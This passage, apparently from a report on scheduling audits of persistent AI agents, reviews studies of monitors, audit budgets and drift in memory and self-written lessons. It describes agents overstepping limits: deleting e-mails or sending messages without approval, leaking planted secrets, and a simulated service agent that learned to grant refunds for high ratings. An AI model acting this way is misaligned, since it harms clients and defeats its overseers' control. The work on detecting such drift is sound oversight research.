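The miss rate is a poor guide because it measures the share of audits that fail, not the harm that goes undetected. An auditor who fails on Monday and Tuesday and succeeds on Wednesday has a miss rate of two thirds. One who waits until the following Monday and succeeds on the first audit has a miss rate of zero, although the corruption has lasted longer. Training also encouraged the program to wait, because its reward was slightly higher for detecting a larger amount of corruption and it was not directly penalized for delay.

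The harm done while waiting needs to be counted separately. Suppose that five more items in 1,000 go wrong every day, and that the auditor can check either 100 items or 20 at a time. Applying the same formula day by day gives these delays, averaged over the possible starting days:

| Schedule | Items checked per day, on average | Average days to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items every day | 100 | 1.9 |
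| 20 items every day | 20 | 4.0 |
| 100 items every fifth day | 20 | 4.4 |

Daily audits of 100 items detect the problem fastest, even though the first one misses it 61 per cent of the time. If only 20 items can be checked per day, daily audits are still slightly faster than larger, less frequent ones. The advantage of less frequent audits is that they reduce the fixed overhead, which for Lin and colleagues is mainly the fee for recording each result on a blockchain. For the accounting firm, it would be the time taken to prepare a snapshot and start the tests. Small daily audits are reasonable if that takes ten minutes, but not if it takes half a day.

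Delaying an audit has no benefit when the drift doesn't grow. Suppose the assistant's April note leads it to send 5 in every 1,000 messages without approval from the first day onward. An audit of 100 messages has a 39 per cent chance of finding an unapproved one, whether it takes place in April or July. To raise the chance to 90 per cent, the firm has to check about 460 messages. Waiting only lets more unapproved messages go out, some of which can't be called back. Waiting makes more sense for a fault that does little harm until it is large, such as letters that get slightly longer every week.

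The data-storage simulation followed one storage computer at a time, with a 30 per cent chance that it was malicious. If it was, the corruption kept growing until an audit found it. An agent's memory may behave this way if each rewriting adds an error, but it may also acquire a single bad rule and never get worse. Lin and colleagues advise against relying entirely on a learned schedule and recommend a minimum and maximum interval between audits, with a fixed schedule of frequent audits as a fallback when data are missing. One of the learning methods they tested shows why such limits are sensible. Its penalty for missed corruption rose to the maximum during training, and from then on it audited at every step, which required as much auditing as the fixed schedule it was meant to improve on.

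### Checking more as evidence accumulates

An auditor can also check continuously and vary how much of the work to examine. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a stream of 1,200 answers in which quality dropped after the first 300, but only in one topic and on one measure, helpfulness. A cheap model scored every answer but could not detect the drop. A strong model, at eight times the price, scored a sample. Li tracked the evidence for each topic and measure with an e-process, the method that treats evidence as money won by betting, and raised an alarm when the evidence for any of them reached 300 units.

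Li compared fixed sampling rates with a rate that rises as the evidence builds up. With a minimum rate of 10 per cent, the rule is

sampling rate = 0.1 + 0.9 × (winnings / 300),

up to a maximum of 1. The results below are for the fainter of two drops in quality, over 60 runs. Costs are relative to having the strong model score every answer.

| Answers scored by the strong model | Cost | Runs that missed the drop | Median delay when detected |
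|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, rising with the evidence | 0.28 | 53% | 706 answers |
| 20%, fixed | 0.33 | 50% | About 660 |
| 30%, fixed | 0.43 | 28% | About 585 |
| All | 1.00 | 2% | 327 |

The rising rate was the cheapest of the four and also the slowest. It missed about as many drops as a fixed rate of 20 per cent, and Li describes the result as a tie. It saved more while nothing was wrong, costing 0.24 against the fixed rate's 0.33. On a more severe drop, the fixed rate cost more but missed the drop in only 12 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent for the rising rate.

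Detection is slow because, under the formula, the winnings have to grow from 1 unit to 30 before the sampling rate reaches 19 per cent, and a faint drift takes a long time to produce that much evidence at a low sampling rate. By the time the rate has risen substantially, the monitor already has most of the evidence it needs. Lowering the minimum rate makes this worse. With a minimum of 5 per cent the monitor missed 82 per cent of the faint drops, and with 1 per cent it missed them all. Li also cites a 2026 proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for a closely related problem, sampling more where uncertainty is high is no better in the long run than a fixed budget.

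The table understates the delays for schedules with less auditing, because it leaves out the runs in which the monitor never raised an alarm. The stream ended 900 answers after the drop. With the rising rate, the monitor missed more than half the drops, so the median delay over all runs must be longer than 900 answers.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on who the strong judge is. At the prices Li used, the strong model could score all 1,200 answers for less than two dollars, so a small firm would do better to pay for that and detect almost every drop in half the time. If the strong judge is a partner reading letters, a saving of two thirds matters a great deal.

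Detection depended more on what the monitor tracked than on how it varied the sampling. When Li pooled all the topics into one score for each measure, the monitor missed the faint drop in every run, at fixed rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. When it tracked each topic separately, it detected half the drops at 20 per cent. The trigger for extra sampling also mattered. Li tried a rule that sampled more when the cheap model's score was close to the pass mark. It detected every faint drop, but sampled so much that the cost rose to about 0.88. Another published rule used the cheap model's scores to predict where evidence would grow, and rarely triggered extra checks because those scores were too high.

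This experiment assumes that the drop is sudden and permanent and that the strong model's scores are correct, though Li drops the second assumption in a separate experiment with an anchor set. If a persistent agent drifted for a week and then overwrote the bad note, auditing at a slowly rising sampling rate would collect even less evidence of the drift.

### Placing a limited number of audits

When several agents pass work to one another, an auditor with a limited budget has to decide whose output to check. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, addressed this for teams of language-model agents that work on one task over several rounds. Before each round, their program gives every earlier output *u* the weight

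*w*(*u*) = (rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

If an agent has gone two rounds without an audit and nine later outputs depend on its work, the weight is 2 × 10 = 20. If another has gone four rounds and two later outputs depend on its work, the weight is 4 × 3 = 12. The program adds up the unchecked weight that reaches each point in the flow of work, places an audit where it would remove the most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It does this instead of auditing the outputs with the highest weights because two of them may lie on the same path. If an audit finds a fault, the system discards the affected work and redoes it.

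Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit with real language models on artificial tasks, in which a fifth of the agents had instructions to introduce errors. On a set of coordination problems, this sabotage reduced the average score from 0.816 to 0.441. With BRA-Audit, the score was 0.821. A system that had agents inspect one another's work in every round scored slightly higher, at 0.836, but BRA-Audit used 17.2 per cent fewer tokens. Across all the tasks, BRA-Audit used between 17.2 and 40.6 per cent fewer tokens than the two most thorough methods.

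The best evidence for placing audits carefully is a comparison with random placement at the same budget. With 40 per cent of outputs audited, the weighted method scored 0.860 on reasoning puzzles and 0.902 on a research-planning task, against 0.820 and 0.821 for random placement. Raising the audited share to 100 per cent added 0.033 on the puzzles and nothing on the research task, so choosing which outputs to audit helped at least as much as auditing the rest.

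Both parts of the weight improved the score on the coordination problems. Removing the time since the last audit lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.758, and removing the number of dependent outputs lowered it to 0.793. More auditing produced more false alarms. In runs without sabotage, the false-alarm rate was zero when the auditor checked 20 per cent of outputs, about 5 per cent when it checked 40 per cent, and 12 to 16 per cent when it checked all of them.

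The accounting firm has only one assistant, but its notes form a similar chain because later tasks depend on them. If nobody has reviewed the note about appointment changes for 12 weeks and the assistant has used it in 30 tasks, its weight is 12 × 31 = 372. A note that one client pays late, unreviewed for 20 weeks and used twice, has a weight of 20 × 3 = 60. Reviewing the first note before the second seems right, but Wang and colleagues did not test extending the method to a single assistant's notes. The weight also leaves out how much harm an error could do, so a rarely used note about bank details would rank near the bottom of the list. The firm would also have to multiply by some estimate of harm.

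In these experiments, the faulty agents are faulty from the beginning, and all the audits fall within a single task. The results show where to put audits in a chain of work already under way, but not how soon an agent that passed its audit will need another.

### Controllers that also choose the response

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, simulated image classifiers whose inputs changed over time, for example when medical images came from a different hospital. Their controller requested more correct labels when warning signs grew stronger, and used the labels to calculate an upper limit on the recent error rate. If this limit was above 20 per cent, the controller passed cases to a person and arranged for the system to be rolled back or retrained.

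On the hospital images, the controller detected drift after 20 steps, never broke the safety limit, and cost 24.6 units. Retraining on a fixed schedule detected drift after 35 steps, broke the limit 9 times, and cost 41.5 units. A system that raised alarms but took no action detected drift after 22 steps, almost as quickly as the controller, but broke the limit 46 times. Most of the controller's benefit over a simple alarm therefore came from how it responded to drift. The costs were assumptions (12 units to retrain, 0.05 for each label), and an organisation with other costs could get a different ranking. Image classification also has a correct answer for every case, while an assistant's work writing to clients usually does not.

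Su simulated a long-lived personal assistant that handles 3,000 tasks and sometimes claims success when it has failed. Su's audit scheduler uses a fixed budget on the checks that add the most detection per unit of budget, and it picks the claims to examine at random. Two independent checks that each catch half of all false claims will together catch 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent, of them.

In this simulation, verifying every task and rewarding the assistant for verified success reduced false claims from 33 to 15 per cent of all claimed successes, but also lowered the value produced per unit of resources from 7.1 to 5.1. The complete system reduced false claims to 12 per cent and raised value per unit of resources to 16.7. It also matched computing power to each task and adjusted the assistant's permissions, so the improvement cannot be credited to the audit scheduler alone. The simulated assistant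 works harder for rewards because Su built that response into the equations.

Su also suggests setting the interval between reviews by how quickly an improvement in behaviour fades, measured in tasks. If half the effect is gone after 20 tasks, reviews should come about every 20 tasks. If that takes 1,000 tasks, monthly reviews may be enough. This is a sensible way to set the interval, but the firm must measure the decay in its own agent.

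### From rounds and answers to days

The accounting firm cannot work out from any of these simulations how many days to leave between audits, partly because they measure time in answers rather than days. Auditing at Li's fixed rate of 30 per cent detected a faint drop after about 585 answers. A firm that sends 20 letters a day would take about 29 working days to produce that many, while one that sends 200 would take about three.

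The harder problem is that the researchers chose how often drift occurs. Burnat and Davidson make it certain from the start, Li has it begin at answer 300, and Wang and colleagues have it affect a fifth of the agents. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a real assistant starts to ignore its rules. The best audit interval depends on that rate, so the interval that works best in a simulation is the best only for the rate its designers assumed.

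A firm can still use a simulation to rule out bad schedules. It could enter its own workload and audit costs, try drift onset rates from once a month to once every two years, and include both drift that grows and drift that doesn't. A schedule that does badly across that whole range is a poor choice whatever the true rate is.

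## Experiments on copies of agents with accumulated memory and context

In a simulation, the designer sets the rate of drift. To measure how fast real agents change, several groups of researchers have given agents the same test at different points in their history. Their results show when an audit could have detected drift.

### Testing a copy

The researchers save a snapshot of the agent after, say, 200 tasks. They start a copy from the snapshot, give it a set of probes, score its answers and delete the copy. They do the same after 400 tasks, 600 tasks and so on, always with the same model and probes. Any change in the scores beyond chance must then come from the memory or context that built up between snapshots.

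Researchers can replay a recorded history to an agent instead of waiting for it to build up memory through live work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues cleared an e-mail agent's memory, rebuilt it by replaying the first 200 messages of a mailbox, and ran the probes in read-only mode so that the agent stored nothing from them. They repeated this with the first 400 messages, and so on.

The copy has to match the original. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared 86 copied histories with the originals, found that all matched, and confirmed that the copies had called no tools and changed no files. The second check matters because deleting a copy doesn't undo what it did. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to buy one laptop for a school. It saves its state, pays one supplier, and then returns to the saved state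 to consider another, but the first payment still stands. If the accounting firm connected a copy of its assistant to the real mail server, a probe about an invented dispute could lead it to email a real client, so the copy needs a mock mailbox and calendar.

Copying an agent takes little time. In *RippleCP* (2026), saving a coding agent's files and history took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring them took 9.7, although the copy left out any running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that captures files and running programs together in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about 2. Running the probes and scoring the answers take most of the time in an audit, so a firm has no reason to audit less often just to avoid making copies.

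### Why the auditor should not question the running agent

A question to a running agent becomes part of its context, and perhaps of its notes, and can change what it does next. *SEAM* (2026) measured this effect in agents that make bookings on websites. The researchers stopped each agent just before the click that would confirm the booking and made identical copies. One copy continued without being questioned, while the other had to answer whether to submit or stop before continuing.

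In tasks where the page itself contained the reason not to make a harmful booking, the question reduced harmful bookings by 17 to 27 percentage points. It had almost no effect when the agent had read the reason several steps earlier, in an email. An auditor who asked a live assistant such questions would sometimes make it safer, but could not tell from the answers when that had happened.

Even an unrelated exchange can change how a model scores after a long session. Ding and colleagues scored how well models kept their usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. One model averaged 1.54 after long coding sessions, and 2.00 when they inserted a short scripted exchange about converting units before scoring it.

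### Unsafe replies from ordinary memories

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether ordinary work can make an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. Their agents were office assistants that answered email for a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 invented messages each, and for Enron employees, whose real email is public. The assistants received the same 40 probes at each test point.

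The researchers tried eight memory designs. The simplest kept every message and returned them all. Another kept only the most recent ones, and a third searched the whole history for text similar to the new message. The remaining five added features such as summaries, importance ratings or a tree of topics.

A reply counted as a violation if it leaked private information, made a commitment beyond the assistant's authority, contradicted established facts or policies, or had an inappropriate tone. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the memory-free reply was safe, the judge quoted the matching passage from the retrieved memory, and the incoming message did not already contain the same detail. Unclear cases did not count.

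In one case, a student asked the registrar's assistant whether a course in spring 2024 would be enough to graduate that May. The assistant answered that the student would still need 29 credits after spring 2024. It had retrieved an old message that gave 29 as the number remaining after spring 2023. That message was correct when the assistant stored it, so a check at that point would have passed it.

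| Agent and memory | Memory-induced violations, as a share of probes |
|---|---|
| Office assistants on invented mail, broad search of a long history | Rising with exposure to about 30–50% |
| Office assistants on invented mail, recent messages only | Roughly flat, often 10–20% |
| Office assistants on Enron mail | About 5–15%, with the same ranking of designs |
| GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, up to 20,000 tokens of memory | Rising to 10% |
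| GPT-5.4 on SecLaw, up to 20,000 tokens of memory | Rising to 30% |

Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse, because a summary can mix up details from different people's cases. An assistant that uses only recent messages avoids most of these errors, but it forgets useful details, such as a client's preference for phone calls.

OpenClaw and SecLaw, in the last two rows, are agents that work on the user's own computer and keep their notes in text files. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave them 20 routine programming jobs. For each job, the agent's memory held a note it had written itself that would expose a password or similar secret if followed uncritically. The researchers then added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work to the memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, violations became more common as the memory grew, and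 no agent ever pointed out the danger.

The risky note was the same at every length, so the harmless material around it must have made the agents less careful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues report a related effect in chat assistants, where innocent personal memories led models to treat harmful requests as legitimate. Reading the notes one by one is therefore not enough for the accounting firm, because the April note about appointments could become more dangerous as the notes around it multiply, even if nobody edits it.

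### Amount of memory or order of events

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the content of an agent's history matters more than its order by changing only the order of the messages, keeping their number and the probes fixed. Shuffling the messages in blocks of 50 left the upward trend largely intact. Shuffling every message individually weakened the trend for some designs, especially the one that stores memories in a tree, but did not remove it. They conclude that accumulated content is the main cause and that order is secondary.

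This supports using the number of tasks to decide when to audit. It doesn't show that every task adds the same risk, because the shuffled histories contained the same messages as the originals. If the later messages were more sensitive, a longer history would include more of them and be riskier in any order. A firm whose work changes with the seasons can therefore expect some batches of a hundred messages to add more risk than others.

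### The rising count in the Enron mailbox

Al-Tawaha and colleagues first ran an agent through 1,867 real Enron emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, and kept a cumulative count of its violations. Violations rose even when the agent had no memory, so fixed probes were necessary.

A cumulative count of violations can never fall. If an agent breaks a rule in exactly 2 per cent of its replies, the count rises steadily, and it rises faster when more mail arrives. At Enron, the volume of mail was surging and its subjects were becoming more sensitive. Using the violation rate instead of the count would correct for the growing volume but not for the more sensitive subjects.

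Suppose the accounting firm's assistant commits 4 violations in January and 15 in June, while a memory-free copy, given the same mail, commits 3 and 12. Then 9 of the assistant's 11 additional violations would have happened without any memory. Clearing the assistant's notes would not prevent those 9, but the firm might still want to deal with them, perhaps by having a person answer disputes over fees.

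The agents with memory committed more violations than the memory-free agent throughout, which is evidence that memory does harm. But the gap can't show whether the harm per message was growing, because the mail was changing at the same time. The fixed probes test for that growth by giving the assistant the same 40 messages at every test point.

### How far to trust the violation rates

The probes were situations in which a memory could plausibly cause trouble, such as a request from a student whose name resembles another's. A rate of 40 per cent on such probes therefore does not mean 40 per cent of all replies. If 1 in 20 ordinary messages were as risky as the probes and the rest were harmless, the rate in daily use would be 2 per cent. Such probes are useful for comparing an agent with its earlier self, but they give a poor estimate of how much damage it does.

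Forty probes also give an imprecise estimate. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for a single test is about 14 percentage points either way, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two neighbouring points. For OpenClaw and SecLaw, 10 and 30 per cent mean 2 and 6 of the 20 probes.

The judge's errors are a larger problem. A person checked 855 pairs of replies and agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labelled memory-induced, though the judge missed none. The real rates may therefore be about half of those reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every length of memory and so cannot create a trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe replies from memory-free agents and 16.5 per cent of those from agents with memory, so false alarms might also become more common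 as memory grows.

Other results in the same work support the trend better. On the Enron mail, the judge made very few errors, and violations still increased with exposure. In the tests on OpenClaw and SecLaw, the researchers could detect leaks without a judge by searching the output for secrets they had planted.

A monitor given only the incoming message and the retrieved memories, before the agent wrote anything, predicted 97 to 98 per cent of the memory-induced violations. Judging from the reported scores, about half of its warnings were false. That is too many to justify blocking every flagged reply, but a firm could reasonably bring an audit forward when these warnings become more frequent.

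### A change of manner in long coding sessions

Ding and colleagues studied a different kind of change. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat typically answers that it has no preferences, but after hours of work on somebody's code it may answer "Python" and explain why. Their main test consists of five such questions about coding and the model itself.

They collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. They took snapshots of one 9,643-step session at 12 points between steps 100 and 8,800, counting each message from the user or the agent as a step. They used the snapshots to test 23 models, one of them at only a single point. As before, a positive drift gap means the real session weakened a model's usual manner more than filler of the same length did.

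The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83, and neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted it. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. On questions with factual answers, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap, so the models had not simply become worse at answering.

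All 23 models read the same transcript, which a Claude model had produced. For models from other developers, the test therefore measures how they respond to a Claude session in their context. They might change more or less over a session of their own.

To find out when the change begins, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at closer intervals near the start of the session. The table shows some of the drift gaps.

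| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Three of the models had changed by step 25 and then changed little more. Each figure is based on 25 answers after the real session and 25 after filler, and most are uncertain by about 0.4 either way. A pilot with five answers measured 0.60 for Haiku on the first step, but the larger test did not confirm this.

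The full collection of sessions showed a similar pattern. In Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first of ten evenly spaced test points and fell by about 0.04 between the first and last thirds of a session. The gap changed little partly because most tests used a window of about 30,000 characters, so later tests did not necessarily contain more text than earlier ones. A repeat with complete histories also found almost no change from start to end, but its interval, from −0.17 to 0.18, is wide for a model whose average gap was only 0.165.

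Compaction did not reliably restore the usual manner. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.019. The interval rules out a complete reset but not a partial one, because a reduction of 0.074 would remove nearly half of the average gap.

### How much depends on the judge and the filler

The average gap of 0.165 comes from one judging model. When judges from five model families scored Sonnet 5's answers, their averages ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and the combined score of two of them was indistinguishable from zero. All the judges still found larger changes in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Some models therefore probably change more than others, but these scores are not a reliable measure of how much any particular model has changed. Tests of newer models in September 2026, with the original judge, found gaps of 1.20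 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

The choice of comparison text also matters. In one set of controls, the gap was 0.20 against filler text and 0.68 against an empty context. Users experience the full 0.68 gap, but these results suggest that most of it came from having any long text in the context, and the rest from the text being real work.

Filler can also make an agent appear to drift. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) filled a persistent agent's context with the same bureaucratic text, repeated, and measured an apparent loss of the agent's distinctive character. With varied text, the agent showed no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. This is another reason to use several fillers.

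### Whether the change harmed the work

Naming a favourite language is harmless in itself, and Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank models by safety. They looked for practical effects in several other tests and found mixed results.

The clearest harm was to the format of answers. The researchers asked for a single command, with no introduction, that another program might run directly. For four Claude models, compliance was 18 to 53 percentage points lower after real sessions than after filler. Answers were also typically 1.5 to 10 times as long, depending on the model and session. Sonnet 4.6 had no trouble when the instruction fixed the exact output, such as one word.

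A newer model, Sonnet 5, met 82 per cent of a set of strict format requests late in a session, and most of its failures were correct answers with unwanted formatting around them. It met 90 per cent after a short reminder of its role and of the need for brief answers, and 89 per cent after an equally short exchange about unit conversions, so the content of the reminder made little difference to this problem.

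Real history seemed to help when the models continued the original work with tools. Their next tool calls were closer to those in the recorded session than when they had an equally long history from an unrelated task. The benefit came almost entirely from cases where the recent work matched the next task, and it weakened when the researchers counted missing or unreadable tool calls as failures. Real history had no consistent effect on new programming tasks. Over three attempts, one task was slightly faster after a real session, although it had first seemed to take 5.6 times as long per turn.

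An accounting firm would not want to discard the assistant's accumulated history to restore its earlier way of responding. It would do better to test the assistant on tasks where format matters, for example whether it still returns only an amount when the invoicing program requests one.

### What the two time courses imply for timing

Memory-induced violations grew over thousands of messages, whereas the change in tone was often complete within 25 steps. These results are compatible because the violations involved unsafe use of stored memories, which accumulate across sessions, while the change in tone was a response to the current context.

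A third set of experiments, reported in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), also found gradual decline. The experiments tested how well ten memory systems retained and used facts over 50 to 200 simulated sessions, and scored the answers against a key, without a judge. Accuracy fell overall, but how fast and in what pattern depended on the memory system. An audit interval that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another that runs on the same model with a different memory system.

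For problems that accumulate, the firm should schedule audits by number of tasks instead of days. The researchers in the e-mail experiment tested every 200 messages so that they could draw a curve, but that spacing is too close for audits of the same size. Suppose the violation rate on risky probes starts at 10 per cent and rises by 1 percentage point with every 100 messages. If the probes are independent, comparing 40 of them with 40 at launch will not reliably detect the rise until the rate reaches about 35 per cent, after 2,500 messages. With 200 probes in the audit and 200 at launch, the comparison will detect a rise to 20 per cent, after 1,000 messages. More frequent audits help only if they contain more probes or if the auditor combines evidence across audits.

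Because problems can appear early, the first audit should take place soon after the agent begins real work. A firm that waits three months may find a change that has been there since the first afternoon. A baseline collected during the first few weeks of use would already include that change, so the firm should compare the agent with its results on the launch tests or with a copy that has no history.

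This first audit has to test the assistant far enough into a session. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no change after 5 steps and a large change after 25, so asking it one question in a new chat would have missed the change. The firm should take some of its snapshots in the middle of a long working session, with the context intact. Once it knows how the assistant behaves there, repeating this test every week is unlikely to reveal much until something else changes.

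A change of model is the most obvious reason to repeat the audit, given the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-6. It can also affect stored memory. Zhu and colleagues compared matching runs with and without a change to the model maintaining the memory. After the change, some memories lost facts they had previously kept, while memories that the agent searched were almost unaffected. If the provider changed the model after 100 messages, an audit due after 1,000 would be too late for that kind of loss.

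## Experiments on agents that rewrite or summarise their own instructions

The e-mail assistants became less safe as old messages accumulated in their memory. Some agents also write instructions for themselves. After each task, the agent reviews what it did and how well it worked, then stores a short lesson. When a similar task arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant lessons and adds them to the model's input. An agent may also save a program it wrote for one task for reuse in later ones, or revise its *workflow*, the sequence of steps it follows for every job.

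A bad update of this kind does more damage than a single mistake. If the accounting firm's assistant wrongly waives one late fee, the firm loses only that fee. But if the client thanks it and the assistant notes that waiving fees keeps clients happy, it may waive the fee in every later dispute, and each grateful reply will seem to confirm the lesson. Compaction can have an equally wide effect if it removes an instruction, because the agent does all its later work without that instruction.

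### The misevolution experiments

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave an early systematic account of this problem, which they call *misevolution*. They let agents change their own model (by training it on data it had generated), memory, tools or workflow, and found safety problems in all four cases.

After one coding agent summarised strategies from its own work over three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Another agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent after it spent 20 rounds improving its workflow for ordinary programming problems. The new workflow only produced three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which can do more harm when the request is harmful.

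The experiments also show that safety can decline gradually or suddenly. In models trained on their own data for 200 steps and tested every 10 steps, it declined gradually. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent on ten requests after every 10 rounds of conversation, and its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs recorded that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Audits every 50 rounds would have passed this agent at round 50 and caught the collapse only at round 100. This was a single simulation with few test requests, so it shows that sudden changes happen but not how often.

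Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below its starting rate.

### Safety tests every twenty tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured the change at regular intervals in seven models. Their agents worked in a simulated household or on simulated websites and stored lessons only from harmless tasks. After every 20 of the household agents' 269 tasks, the researchers gave them a separate set of 269 hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on. They tested the web agents every 10 tasks.

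The main measure was the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful instructions that the agent carried out. Despite the name, nobody had tampered with the agents' memories. In the household tests, the rate rose sharply, then levelled off, and no model's rate returned to its starting level. The table gives the percentages for five of the models. In the control condition, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount.

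| Model | Household, before | Household, with lessons | Household, control | Web, before | Web, with lessons | Web, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 | 65 | 79 | 68 |

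The lessons, not the extra length, therefore caused most of the rise. The control isn't perfectly neutral because the longer instructions added some constraints, which may be why two household rates fell below their starting level. The rates with lessons were still higher in every row.

Annotators read the cases in which an agent had behaved safely without lessons and unsafely with them, to find out why. Most of the lessons responsible for the change described how to do a task, such as opening a container and putting an object inside. None was harmful by itself, but together they encouraged the agent to act when it should have refused. Retrieving more lessons at a time made this worse.

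In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Those agents had been safe before only because they failed at the task. Part of the rise therefore comes from greater competence, but this does not make the household any safer.

Storing examples of refusals kept the attack success rate down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. An auditor would have to test both harmful requests and ordinary work to detect the loss of safety and the drop in completed tasks.

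Zhao and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps on the web. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent and never returned to its starting level. This is thin evidence for the continued decline they describe, and better evidence that the agent did not recover. With 657 test cases, two independent samples could differ by about 5 percentage points by chance, though repeating the same cases reduces that error.

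If an agent learns this way, the firm should audit it most often during its first few dozen tasks. The firm can test less often once the results level off, but the refund case is a good reason not to stop. The seven models are well behind today's best, so a firm should measure the size of the early rise in its own agent.

### Checking an update before the agent keeps it

Since one bad lesson can affect so many tasks, the obvious remedy is to test each lesson before the agent stores it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for agents that trade in simulated markets. Each agent had five opportunities to update its written skills, and the researchers tested a snapshot on unseen tasks after each one.

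In one experiment, the agent proposed several new versions of its skills at each update. An open policy let it adopt new versions freely, while a safeguarded policy required a new version to show an improvement without making earlier results worse. The researchers then tested every version on unseen tasks to see whether the policy had chosen well.

| Result on unseen tasks | Open policy | Safeguarded policy |
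|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the update check and unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

"Harmful" here means that the agent traded worse, not that it did anything dangerous. The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, mainly by accepting far fewer updates overall. They did not make the check better at predicting later results, which it matched only about 56 per cent of the time under either policy. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same comparison shows a smaller fall of 3.3 percentage points, so the halving may overstate the effect.

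Even at the halved rate of 6.2 per cent per update, an agent has a 72 per cent chance of accepting at least one harmful update over 20 updates, if the updates are independent. At the open policy's rate, the chance is 93 per cent. A firm that relied entirely on checking updates would probably still end up with a harmful one.

*Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) describes a different kind of check that was more successful. A telecoms customer-service agent revised its standing instructions ten times. The software stored the instructions as a network, with related ones linked, and checked only the instructions around each edit for contradictions and repetition. After the ten revisions, the agent completed 66 per cent of test tasks on all three attempts, compared with 19 per cent for an agent that kept its instructions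 as ordinary text. Before any revisions, the figure was 9 per cent.

Good checks at the time of an update are therefore worth having, but this comparison covers one model and one kind of work, and the methods had unequal computing budgets. The check examines whether the instructions are consistent with one another, and an agent can behave badly even when they are.

A check made at the time of an update cannot cover what happens afterwards. The assistant's April note would have passed a test on April's ordinary appointments, before the calendar program changed and the fee disputes began. A later update can also damage something that used to work. Lin and colleagues taught agents one skill and then three unrelated ones. With one learning method, performance on the first skill fell in about 21 per cent of cases, slightly less often than for an agent that stored nothing. But when it fell, the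 average loss was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent that stored nothing. When market conditions reversed, no method reliably corrected the old rule.

A later audit can test all the accumulated updates together, under current conditions. Checking each update when it is made is still useful because it can stop an obvious mistake before it reaches a client.

### How often compaction removes a rule

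Compaction changes an agent's instructions without anyone proposing an edit. Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's e-mail task in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but when it was prompted only to continue afterwards, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

The summary kept the instruction to wait in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted e-mails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore the main cause of the deletions, but this model sometimes disobeyed it even when it was present.

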